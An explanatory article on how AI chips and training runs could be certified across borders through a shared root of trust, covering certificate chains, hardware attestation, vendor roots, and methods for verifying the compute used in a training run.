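# Certifying AI Compute and Training Runs Across Borders Through a Shared Root of Trust

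## What is a root of trust, and what would it certify in AI?

A root of trust is the point at which checking stops. Any system for checking digital statements needs one, because if one key certifies another, something else must certify the first key, and the chain has to end somewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted."

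Roots of trust come up in AI governance because recent AI chips can sign statements, called attestations, about what they are and what software they run. A government could treat these as evidence about how somebody trained a model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out the options in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Chips might report how much computation a training run used, which other chips they were connected to, or where they are. Much of this is still open research, including how to stop a state-level attacker from tampering with the chip.

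Certification would have several uses across borders. If a law imposes duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the regulator needs evidence of how much a training run used, even if it took place abroad. If a government allows chip exports on conditions about where the chips go and who keeps them, the buyer needs a way to show compliance. States that had agreed to limit some kind of training would each want evidence that the others were complying.

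The things to certify are the chip, the training run and the model, and their differences complicate certification. A chip is a physical object that can hold its own secret key. A training run is an event that has usually ended by the time a regulator looks into it, so some organisation has to compile and sign a record of it. A model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. A certificate can only identify the model by its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which changes if any part of the file changes) and link that hash to a training run.

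### From a key to a chain

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder gives out. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over a document. The public key lets anyone check that signature but not create one. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. The US federal standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. This matters across borders because a regulator may need to convince a court or another government.

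All of this requires the checker to know whose public key it is, and a certificate supplies that information. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's main standard for certificates, describes a certificate as a data structure, signed by a certificate authority, that binds a public key to a named subject. A certificate is valid for a limited time, and because anyone can check its signature and dates, it can be sent over untrusted channels.

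In a hypothetical hierarchy (none exists today), several states accept one top key, the shared root. The body that holds it signs a certificate for Country A's national authority, which signs one for a data centre operator. The operator signs a record of one training run: the computation it used, the code, the data and the hash of the resulting weights. A regulator in Country B, who has never dealt with the operator, receives the record and both certificates.

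The regulator already holds one thing, the public key of the shared root. This is its trust anchor, a key it accepts without further proof. The anchor has to reach the regulator by some trustworthy route outside the certificate system, perhaps an official carrying it over in person, because no certificate in the chain can vouch for the top. From there the check runs downwards:

1. **The national authority's certificate.** The regulator checks the signature with the shared root's public key. The certificate also has to be in date, the root must not have withdrawn it, and it has to name the root as its issuer. If all that holds, the regulator takes the authority's public key out of the certificate and carries it to the next link.
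2. **The operator's certificate.** The same tests apply, now with the national authority's key and name, and against the authority's own list of withdrawn certificates.
3. **The training-run record.** The record is not a certificate, and the standard's procedure has ended by this point. The regulator uses the operator's public key to check the signature on the record itself.

Certificates can also carry limits, which the regulator checks as it follows the chain down from the root. The shared root might allow Country A's authority to certify only organisations in Country A, so the regulator would reject a certificate that it signed for a company in Country C. The operator's certificate marks it as an "end entity", so the operator cannot certify anyone else. Policy identifiers label the rules under which an authority issued a certificate, and a regulator can require that at least one label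 it accepts is valid for the whole chain. If Country A had certified an operator only for customs paperwork, for example, the operator could not use that certificate to report training runs.

Dates complicate certification because a model can stay in use long after its training ended. The standard's procedure tests a certificate chain as of today. Software may also test it as of a past date, but Cooper notes that no mechanism exists for validating a certificate at a time outside its validity period. The regulator would probably want to know whether the certificates were valid on the day the operator signed, and would then need independent proof of that date.

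The procedure leaves open the choice of anchor, which Cooper calls "a matter of policy". The anchor may be the top of a hierarchy or any other authority, and the tests stay the same. If the regulator in Country B held the key of Country A's authority directly, it could start there and skip the shared root. A 1993 standard for secure email prescribed a single root, run under the auspices of the Internet Society, with policy authorities beneath it and ordinary certificate authorities beneath those. Later certificates could carry their own limits, and the successor standard dropped the fixed hierarchy. Any case for a shared root in AI therefore has to rest on politics and administration, since the mathematics works without one.

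### How a chip's statement reaches a foreign regulator

The chain extends trust in keys from one organisation to the next, but it gives the regulator no reason to think that the operator's record matches what the chips did. The operator needs attestation for that. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a standard. It defines roles and messages but leaves formats and protocols to others, and one organisation can fill several roles.

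| Role | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | An AI chip in the operator's data centre |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The chip maker for firmware, a software developer for the training code |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs a result | A testing body in Country A |
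| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The regulator in Country B |

When a chip starts, code fixed in its hardware measures the next layer of software, typically by hashing it, before letting it run, and that layer measures the one above. To find out what the chip is running, the testing body sends it a nonce, an unpredictable number generated for that request. A protected part of the chip signs the measurements together with the nonce, and the signed bundle is the evidence. Because the nonce did not exist before the request, an operator cannot pass off an earlier bundle as a new one. However, the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may be older.

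The testing body then uses the endorsement to check that the signing key belongs to a chip. The endorsement is typically a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. The testing body checks the certificate against the manufacturer's key, which it holds as its own trust anchor. Next it compares the measurements with the reference values, applies its policy, and writes an attestation result, which it signs with its own key. The operator forwards the result to Country B, where the regulator checks the testing body's signature and applies its own policy.

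Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a state similarly checks a citizen's papers, such as a birth certificate, and issues a passport that a foreign immigration desk will accept without seeing those papers. In their alternative, the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it without examining it to a verifier of the relying party's choice.

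The choice matters for two governments that are wary of each other. Under the passport model, Country B depends on the honesty of a testing body in Country A. Under the background-check model, Country B can pick a verifier it trusts, but detailed evidence about Country A's machines then leaves the country. RFC 9334 warns that such evidence can help an attacker, for instance by revealing weak firmware. It also suggests a partial remedy for the passport model, which is for the relying party to require the verifier to attest to its own state first. That would catch malware on the testing body's computers but would do little about a testing body that had been told to lie.

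Trust anchors therefore sit in two places. The verifier stores the chip makers' keys, and the regulator stores the verifier's key or the key of some authority above it. A shared root fits most naturally in the regulator's store. Placing it there is also practical, because evidence varies by chip maker but a verifier can report its results in vendor-neutral terms, so the regulator does not need to understand every chip on the market.

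### Three meanings of "certified"

People use "certified" to mean that someone has vouched for a key, judged a statement to be true, or granted legal approval. Confusing these meanings can make a proposal for a shared root sound much stronger than it is.

The chain of certificates authenticates a key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, a preprint that applies RFC 9334 to the records AI agents keep of their actions, explains that the signature shows the record came from a key the operator's software holds, but not what that software was. He ran a small test on an emulated Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores measurements and signs them. One of its registers held a stand-in for the fingerprint of an AI model. When he changed the stand-in, the signature still verified, and only the comparison with the reference values exposed the swap.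 Verification also failed for an old signed bundle replayed against a new nonce and for a forged outcome attached to a valid bundle. The test ran on one workstation, with no physical security chip and no real model, so it is evidence about the logic of the checks, not about how hard the hardware is to fool.

A match in the verifier's comparison shows only that the software is the expected software. Someone still has to know whether that software counts computation accurately. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the module's specification, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. It also concedes that an opaque hash offers no meaningful protection when a state compels a cloud provider to deploy a doctored build. This matters for cross-border certification, where the fear is often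 that the other government will pressure its own companies. The group suggests one vetted audit that all customers can rely on, and public release of the software with a log that prevents anyone from altering the record later. Either would help a foreign regulator, provided that it trusted the auditor or had the staff to read the code.

Legal approval is a decision made under a country's law, and a signature check cannot grant it. Cooper says the certificate standard prescribes no legally binding rules or duties. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, an AI chip could be genuine, run approved software and pass every test while sitting in the data centre of a firm that export law bars from having it.

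A shared root by itself only authenticates keys. Its holders can attach conditions, for example that a national authority must inspect an operator before certifying it, and the policy label in the certificate can refer to those conditions. The label's value would then depend on how well the inspectors judged operators. Each government would still make its own approval decisions.

### Which root?

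"Root" also has more than one meaning, and each refers to a different part of the system. The *hardware root of trust* is the key inside the chip and the first code it runs, and everything the chip later signs depends on them. Software running above this layer cannot check it, because that software starts only after the layer has done its work. Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" for components that someone must vouch for because nothing generates evidence about them. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), designers often build roots of trust in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with what they do.

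The *vendor root* is the chip maker's top key, which the company uses to vouch for the keys in its chips, usually through intermediate certificates. In the invented case, the *shared root* would belong to a body that several governments had set up or agreed to accept, and it would certify authorities rather than chips. The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's role. A thief who extracts the key from one chip can impersonate that chip, though a design flaw may expose every chip of the same model. Someone with the vendor root's private key could certify chips that do not exist, and someone with the shared root's private key could certify a fake national authority.

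Sokolov observes that hardware attestation shifts trust rather than removing it, since the checker must now trust the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. A shared root would shift some of that trust to the people who hold its key, but the checker would still depend on the chip maker. If a maker endorsed a key that had never been inside a chip, the holder of that key could sign whatever measurements the verifier expected, and the regulator in Country B would find nothing wrong with the chain.

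## Who vouches for an AI chip today?

The company that made the chip vouches for it. NVIDIA holds the root key for the graphics processing units (GPUs) it sells to data centres, publishes the reference values for them, and answers queries about withdrawn certificates. It also offers to do the checking through an attestation suite that includes a verifier, a reference-value service and a revocation service. A foreign regulator can run the verifier on its own computers instead, but it still relies on NVIDIA for the root, the reference values and the revocation answers.

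### One GPU, from the factory to a checked report

NVIDIA has only partly disclosed how its GPUs perform attestation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest from driver code, public documents and tests on an H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU.

At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a private device identity key into the GPU, and a provisioning authority inside NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the private key never reaches software, firmware or the host machine. The certificate chain runs from the device's certificate to the provisioning authority's, then to one for the GPU model, and ends at NVIDIA's self-signed root.

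NVIDIA's documentation for its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack, shows how a company might divide up this work. For the security module in a tray, NVIDIA keeps one intermediate certificate authority at headquarters, which certifies several more for each manufacturing facility. The facility's authority signs the device certificates, so whether the chain can be trusted depends partly on what happens at the factory.

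When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change loads and authenticates the next layer of firmware. On some boards, a controller made by another company, Microchip, acts even earlier and helps authenticate the first firmware, according to an NVIDIA engineer's account cited by Gu and colleagues.

The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. In simplified form:

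attestation key = *f*(fused secret, hash of firmware)

If someone changes the measured firmware, the function produces a different key, and the old certificate no longer matches it. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard, uses the same idea to build a device's identity layer by layer as it boots. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card uses DICE. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card generates two certificates each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

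On the GPU, the device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. This makes a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root.

A verifier retrieves the certificate chain through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that a machine's components use to identify themselves to one another. One component requests another's certificate chain, which is stored in a numbered slot, and then requests signed measurements. The GPU and its driver also use SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt traffic between them.

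The verifier sends a nonce and collects the five certificates, two from the GPU itself and three from the driver. An operator might have tampered with the driver, so the verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses a local copy as its trust anchor. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the root file normally comes with NVIDIA's own verification software, and a user who has lost it may need to reinstall the software. A regulator would probably want to receive the root certificate through a more formal channel.

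The verifier checks the signatures up to the root. It also uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask NVIDIA's status service whether each certificate has been revoked, instead of waiting for the next published list of revoked certificates.

The verifier then turns to the GPU's report, which Gu and colleagues found to contain 64 measurement records and a block identifying the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions. These files have their own certificate chain, which ends in a different root, and the verifier holds a local copy of that root too. If every measurement matches a value that the files allow, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

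The output is a set of signed claims. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, they include the nonce, the overall result, when the certificates expire, and the reason for any revocation.

NVIDIA revokes software as well as devices. If the status service shows that the certificate behind a reference file has been revoked, NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide instructs users to treat that driver or firmware version as unusable and switch to another. NVIDIA can therefore retire a version for everyone who follows its procedure, including a foreign regulator that had approved it.

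A successful check gives good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approves of. It gives little evidence about the job the GPU is running, and NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". The check also assumes that the operator can't carry out sophisticated physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts such attacks outside the protection offered. That may be acceptable for a company renting GPUs from a large cloud provider, but it is a more serious gap if the operator is a government that has the chips in its own building and could try to extract their keys.

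### Does NVIDIA admit any other root?

Who vouches for an AI chip depends on the component. Several of NVIDIA's boards carry an external root of trust, a small separate chip that measures and attests to the firmware of a larger one. According to NVIDIA (2026), every certificate chain for these leads to an NVIDIA root, and the company does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

The ConnectX-9 card is more open. NVIDIA's certificate chain occupies SPDM slot 0, and customers can put their own chains in other slots. A public authority could in principle add one too. But it would first want to confirm that the card was genuine, and the obvious way to do that is to check slot 0, so its chain would depend on trust in NVIDIA's.

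It is less clear whether GPUs could have a second device chain. The procedure that Gu and colleagues traced has only one, which ends at NVIDIA's root. That describes how the system works now, which is weaker than the outright exclusion NVIDIA states for the external chips. Anyone planning a scheme around GPUs would need NVIDIA to confirm whether a second chain is possible.

NVIDIA also has more than one root. A GPU's identity and its reference files lead to different ones. For newer products, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a three-level chain with its own root, used only for signing reference values. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* adds a platform identity root for the switch trays in its latest racks. An authority that accepted a device root but not the reference-value root would know that a chip was genuine but have no trusted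 list of what it should be running.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a way to identify chips without vendor keys, because many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no way to obtain vendor attestation. The software measures tiny differences in timing across the chip. In the paper's tests, these differences distinguished individual NVIDIA Blackwell chips with 100% accuracy, and other measurements revealed the class of hardware and a coarse location. A regulator could use a similar method to notice that an operator had swapped a previously measured chip. But timing differences do not show that the chip ran an approved training program, so the method would supplement a signed software measurement, not replace it.

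### The processor next to the GPU

In a training job, a central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the program that gives the GPU its work. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a CPU that can run a protected virtual machine, whose memory the computer's operator should be unable to read. The CPU must therefore support either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), for which NVIDIA recommends the SEV-SNP version.

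More than one company vouches for an AI server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers with B200 GPUs and Intel processors. The relying party checks both a TDX quote (Intel's signed statement about the virtual machine) and NVIDIA's report on the GPU. The quote matters more to anyone interested in the training program, because the CPU measures the software in the virtual machine.

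Intel's and AMD's certificate chains are structured much like NVIDIA's. Intel's root certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies a key for the individual processor, which in turn certifies the key that signs the quote. AMD's root signs an intermediate key, which certifies a key specific to one chip and its firmware version, so a processor reporting under newer firmware uses a new key and needs a new certificate. Both chip makers can say which firmware is current, but the customer has to supply the expected measurement of its own virtual machine.

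| Hardware | Who holds the root | Who publishes reference values | Who runs the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, for driver and firmware | NVIDIA's service, or the user with NVIDIA's software |
| Intel CPU with TDX | Intel | Intel for the platform; the customer for its virtual machine | Intel, NVIDIA's service, a cloud provider or the customer |
| AMD CPU with SEV-SNP | AMD | AMD for the platform; the customer for its virtual machine | NVIDIA's service, a cloud provider or the customer |

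NVIDIA appears in every row of the last column because its remote service accepts the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements as one bundle. This is convenient for customers, but a regulator using the service would be relying on NVIDIA's judgement of another supplier's chip. The regulator could avoid that by using a verifier it controls.

Including Chinese hardware would add more roots of trust. Hygon makes server processors derived from a licensed AMD design, and its protected virtual machines follow a similar pattern with Hygon's own root. Less public information is available about attestation on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which compete with NVIDIA's GPUs. A certification scheme that covered them would need Huawei to provide, as NVIDIA does, a root certificate that outsiders can obtain, reference values for each software version, and some way to learn about revoked keys. Without these,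 a foreign verifier could not check a signed statement from an Ascend chip.

### From one chip to a cluster

Training a large model takes many GPUs working together, so a verifier also has to know which chips took part and how they were connected. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues treated this as an open research question and suggested encrypting the connections between chips as one approach. NVIDIA's hardware has since moved toward encrypting these connections.

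On Hopper systems, one protected virtual machine can use eight GPUs joined by four switches. NVIDIA supplies a tool that checks each GPU and switch, and then how they are connected. However, traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, is unencrypted, so someone with physical access could try to read or alter it even if every device had passed its check.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, though the feature seems to have reached customers in stages. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed the B200 with single-GPU support. NVIDIA now says its B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption, so the limits described in a 2025 paper may be out of date, depending on which software release it covered.

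NVIDIA's next generation extends the security boundary to a whole rack. The company describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and says the system is in full production. The CPUs are NVIDIA's own, so a buyer loses the partial check of having Intel or AMD vouch for half of the machine, although a verifier would have fewer companies' formats and keys to deal with.

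A frontier training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 of these racks, and O'Gara and colleagues say more than 100,000 is typical for the largest developers. Somebody would have to combine the attestations from all the racks and show that they belonged to the same job.

Each component signs only its own report. In the switch tray of the GB200, a Blackwell rack system, NVIDIA lists five components that answer over SPDM. Each measures one piece of firmware or one circuit configuration. NVIDIA also lists a separate security module that reports how the operating system started. A controller inside the tray collects the SPDM answers for the outside verifier. The verifier can therefore see six valid signatures without being sure that they all came from the same tray.

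An operator could exploit this in a relay attack, in which a machine forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere and returns that chip's answer as its own. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces one component with another that also holds valid certificates. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a conference talk in June on attestation across racks and several machines at once. They said the industry still has to bind separate components into one trusted system, make implementations consistent and set the missing standards for attestation policy.

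Current hardware provides strong evidence about a single GPU and reasonably good evidence about a group of eight. NVIDIA says it also provides evidence about a rack, but no outside study comparable to Gu and colleagues' study yet supports that claim.

### Open circuits and common formats

One complaint about this arrangement is that outsiders cannot inspect what they must trust. Gu and colleagues encountered this problem when they scanned an H100's control registers, which hold settings and status information. After they switched on confidential mode, nearly all of about 4.2 million reads returned zeros or errors, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what the registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether those values were harmless and asked the company to explain them.

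Open designs for a hardware root of trust, such as Caliptra and OpenTitan, are a partial answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put a "guarantee processor" between an AI chip and the outside world to monitor instructions and data transfers. Petrie and colleagues recommend a design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the processor's root of trust.

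Engineers in any country could read a published design and look for back doors. They would still need to inspect physical chips for evidence that the factory had built the published circuit. Someone also has to certify each chip's identity key. If NVIDIA and Huawei both built the same Caliptra design into their chips, each could sign its own devices. A regulator would then have to trust two separate roots, although it would need to study only one circuit.

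A shared format for evidence has the same limit. In August 2026, The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. NVIDIA is not among the named backers. A TRACE record links the environment an AI agent ran in, its software, the policies applied to it and the tools it used. The specification reuses the attester, verifier and relying-party roles from RFC 9334, along with an existing token format for the claims and a draft standard for entering statements in a public log (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

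A common format would save work, since formats differ even among one company's products. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* notes that its BlueField-3 network processor follows a draft version of a DICE standard and files its firmware hash under an identifier reserved for something else. Software written for the final standard may look for the hash in the wrong place. A regulator with ten suppliers would have to find and handle many such differences.

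OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that under the foundation "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". That may become true of the record's format, but not of the hardware evidence inside it, because AMD's root still determines whether a processor counts as an AMD processor. TRACE also starts from AI agents in use, so it would need additions to record a training run. It is also uncertain who will lead the technical work. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition.

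### How a public authority could enter the chain

A public authority could join these chains by countersigning the makers' root keys or by having its own key placed in chips at manufacture. Countersigning is much easier. The authority would sign a certificate for NVIDIA's public root key, for example. A regulator would then start its checks from the authority's key and accept NVIDIA's root only because the authority had certified it.

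Countersigning NVIDIA's root needs no change to any chip, so it would work for hardware already in data centres. It may not need NVIDIA's consent, since a root's public key is meant to be public. But NVIDIA's standard software uses its own local copy of the root, and the regulator would need a verifier that accepted the longer chain. The authority would also have to countersign the roots behind reference values, and the roots of Intel, AMD and any other maker it wanted to include.

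It could sign NVIDIA's certificate for one GPU model instead of the root, so that the regulator would accept only that model. It could also set a short expiry date and renew only after inspecting the facilities where NVIDIA certifies devices. But it would learn nothing about individual chips, so a factory's certificate for a chip that doesn't exist would still pass.

The alternative is for the authority to have its own key in each chip, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of key. A public key in permanent memory lets a chip recognise the authority's instructions. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip use such keys to check licences and block essential functions when a licence is missing. This gives the licensing authority control over the chip but does not make the chip's reports more credible.

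To get better evidence, the authority would need to certify a private key inside the chip. Its inspectors could oversee the production line while each chip generated a key pair, sign a certificate for the public key, and store this certificate beside the maker's. A regulator could then require both certificate chains, so that neither NVIDIA nor the authority could vouch for a nonexistent chip on its own. The maker would still control the circuit and the firmware, however, so a dishonest maker could build a real chip that had two valid certificates but signed false measurements.

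This would also be slow. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and another four years for enough chips to have them. Adding a certificate should take less engineering, especially if GPUs gained the spare slots that ConnectX-9 cards already have, but old chips would take just as long to retire. Buyers would also have to accept the key. Those in China, where US chips already face distrust, might see a foreign authority's key as another reason to buy elsewhere.

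An authority could combine the two methods by countersigning the roots of chips already in use and requiring its own certificate in later models. During the changeover, the verifier would need a way to tell which models should carry the authority's certificate, because otherwise an operator could leave it out and present a new chip as an old one.

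## What can an attestation of a training run prove?

A chip's attestation covers one device at one moment, but rules on AI training usually refer to a whole run. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Ansari notes that such rules still depend on developers' self-reported figures. None of the jurisdictions he examined (the EU, the US and the UK) has an independent technical way to check them.

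To check such a figure, someone would have to combine millions of chip statements into a record of one run. That takes only ordinary cryptography, but it is much harder to show that no statements are missing or that the declared data and code produced the model.

### Building the record

There is no settled format for a training-run record, so the following run is invented. An operator trains a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

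10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 60 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about twice the EU threshold. For comparison, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 NVIDIA H100s, according to figures cited in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

Every hour, each chip signs a statement containing its identity, a fresh nonce, a hash of the training code and the number of operations it has performed since its last statement. Existing hardware can sign software measurements, but the operation count is harder to trust. Ansari reports that H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but they were meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. He says tamper-resistant counters still need research and development. A record made today would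 probably have to take the count from the training software, so someone would have to inspect that software first.

The operator also hashes the dataset and the starting weights before training, saves and hashes snapshots of the weights along the way, and hashes the final weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives a similar list for the smaller job of adapting an existing model. The developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model, the run's settings and the final model, along with cryptographic proofs for each pass through the data.

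If 10,000 chips report hourly for 60 days, they produce 14.4 million statements. The operator can summarise these with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. To build it, the operator hashes each statement, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top hash remains. Changing any statement would change the top hash. The training-run attestation is a short summary, signed by the operator, that contains the top hash, the total operations, and the hashes of the code, data and weights.

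A regulator can check one of the 14,400,000 statements without seeing the others. The operator sends the statement and 24 hashes, one from each level of the tree, and the regulator recomputes the path to the top. Twenty-four levels are enough because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 768 bytes.

### What if the operator leaves something out?

The tree can prove that a statement is in the record, but not that the operator included every statement. Suppose the operator leaves out 5,700 of the 10,000 chips, so the tree covers only 43% of the chip-hours. The recorded total falls to about 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. Every signature is still valid, and the operator can still prove that any statement in the smaller tree belongs to it, using 23 hashes instead of 24.

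If each chip numbers its statements, some omissions would be easy to catch because missing hours would leave a gap in the sequence. Chips fail, so the regulator would have to tolerate some gaps. In this example the operator has to hide 52% of the chip-hours to get under the threshold, so an allowance of a few percent would not be enough. But for a run of 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, the operator would only have to hide 3%, which the allowance might cover.

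A chip that the operator leaves out entirely creates no gap, so the regulator needs a separate list of the chips at the site, perhaps from an inspection, to notice it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a broader approach called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what all the data centre's chips did, and a verifier checks the entries. The operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

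The model provides another check on the reported compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every input) takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 230 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An operator that reported only 43% of this would have to claim that the model was trained on about 6.5 trillion tokens. Its record of how the weights were produced would then be false, and someone who repeated parts of the training might discover this.

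The operator could also split the run into three records of about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations each. The final weights in one record would be the starting weights in the next. If a regulator had all three records, it could compare the hashes and add up the totals.

### Repeating parts of the run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves snapshots of the weights and records the settings and the order of the data batches used between them. A verifier loads one snapshot, repeats the training steps that followed, and checks whether the result is close to the next snapshot.

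Yonadav Shavit applied this idea to international rules in 2023. In his proposal, AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they held. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with enough information to prove how it had produced those snapshots. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so nobody could build a large untracked stock.

Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tries to verify a run without repeating most of the training. Language models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, so the verifier checks whether a snapshot of the model does unusually well on the data the trainer claims to have used just before it.

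*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these early methods against an attacker who knew the rules and made small, targeted changes during training. The attacker got past each method in at least one setting. Proof-of-training-data also has trouble detecting secretly added data, since a model that shows signs of the declared data may also have been trained on other data.

Newer systems still repeat part of the run. If a fraction *f* of the run's segments is false and the verifier repeats *k* random segments, then:

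chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 460 segments chosen at random gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the false ones, however long the run was. But if only one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is below 5%. Sampling is therefore better at catching an operator that invented a large part of a run than one that added a small amount of forbidden data.

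The operator must not know in advance which segments the verifier will pick, or it could compute only those honestly. In *SciCheck* (2026), the operator therefore commits to a hash tree of its snapshots after each pass through the data. A random number generated after the commitment selects the segments to check, and the operator can delete the other snapshots. This may save little storage for large language models, which often see most of their data only once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one snapshot of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes.

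An honest repeat of a training run will also usually produce slightly different weights, and therefore a completely different hash. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which can vary from one GPU run to the next. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatched hash "proves nothing" about tampering with a trained model.

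One response is to allow small differences. Su and colleagues repeat honest training on various GPUs, measure how far the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) drift apart, and reject anything outside that range. They designed the system for companies that pay someone else to post-train, or adapt, an existing model. In their tests on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, it caught every attack they tried, including skipped data and lower-precision arithmetic. With fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. It added 14.3% to the computation on a Qwen3 language model, and checking at intervals of 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

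Some of the system's assumptions fit a commercial contract better than a treaty. It relies on a committee with an honest majority to check the training run, and a provider that cheats loses a deposit. Losing a deposit would hardly deter a government that wanted a secret military model. The system also doesn't keep the training data private during a dispute.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to a full attestation of a training run. It describes software that runs beside the training program and adds an entry to a signed chain at every update. Each entry contains hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. The software also repeats about 1% of the updates during training. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In runs on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

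The system detected nearly all cases in which the trainer added, removed or swapped enough data to poison a model. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the checks caught every meaningful change. These are good results, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than their biggest model, and a frontier run uses thousands of times more GPUs.

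The verifier can ask whether the trainer used a particular text. To confirm that the trainer left it out, the verifier needs access to the training data as well as the model. Even then, the search relies on exact matches, so it would probably miss a translation or paraphrase of a forbidden document. A hash of the dataset identifies the file but doesn't show its contents, so someone still has to read the data or run an agreed test on it.

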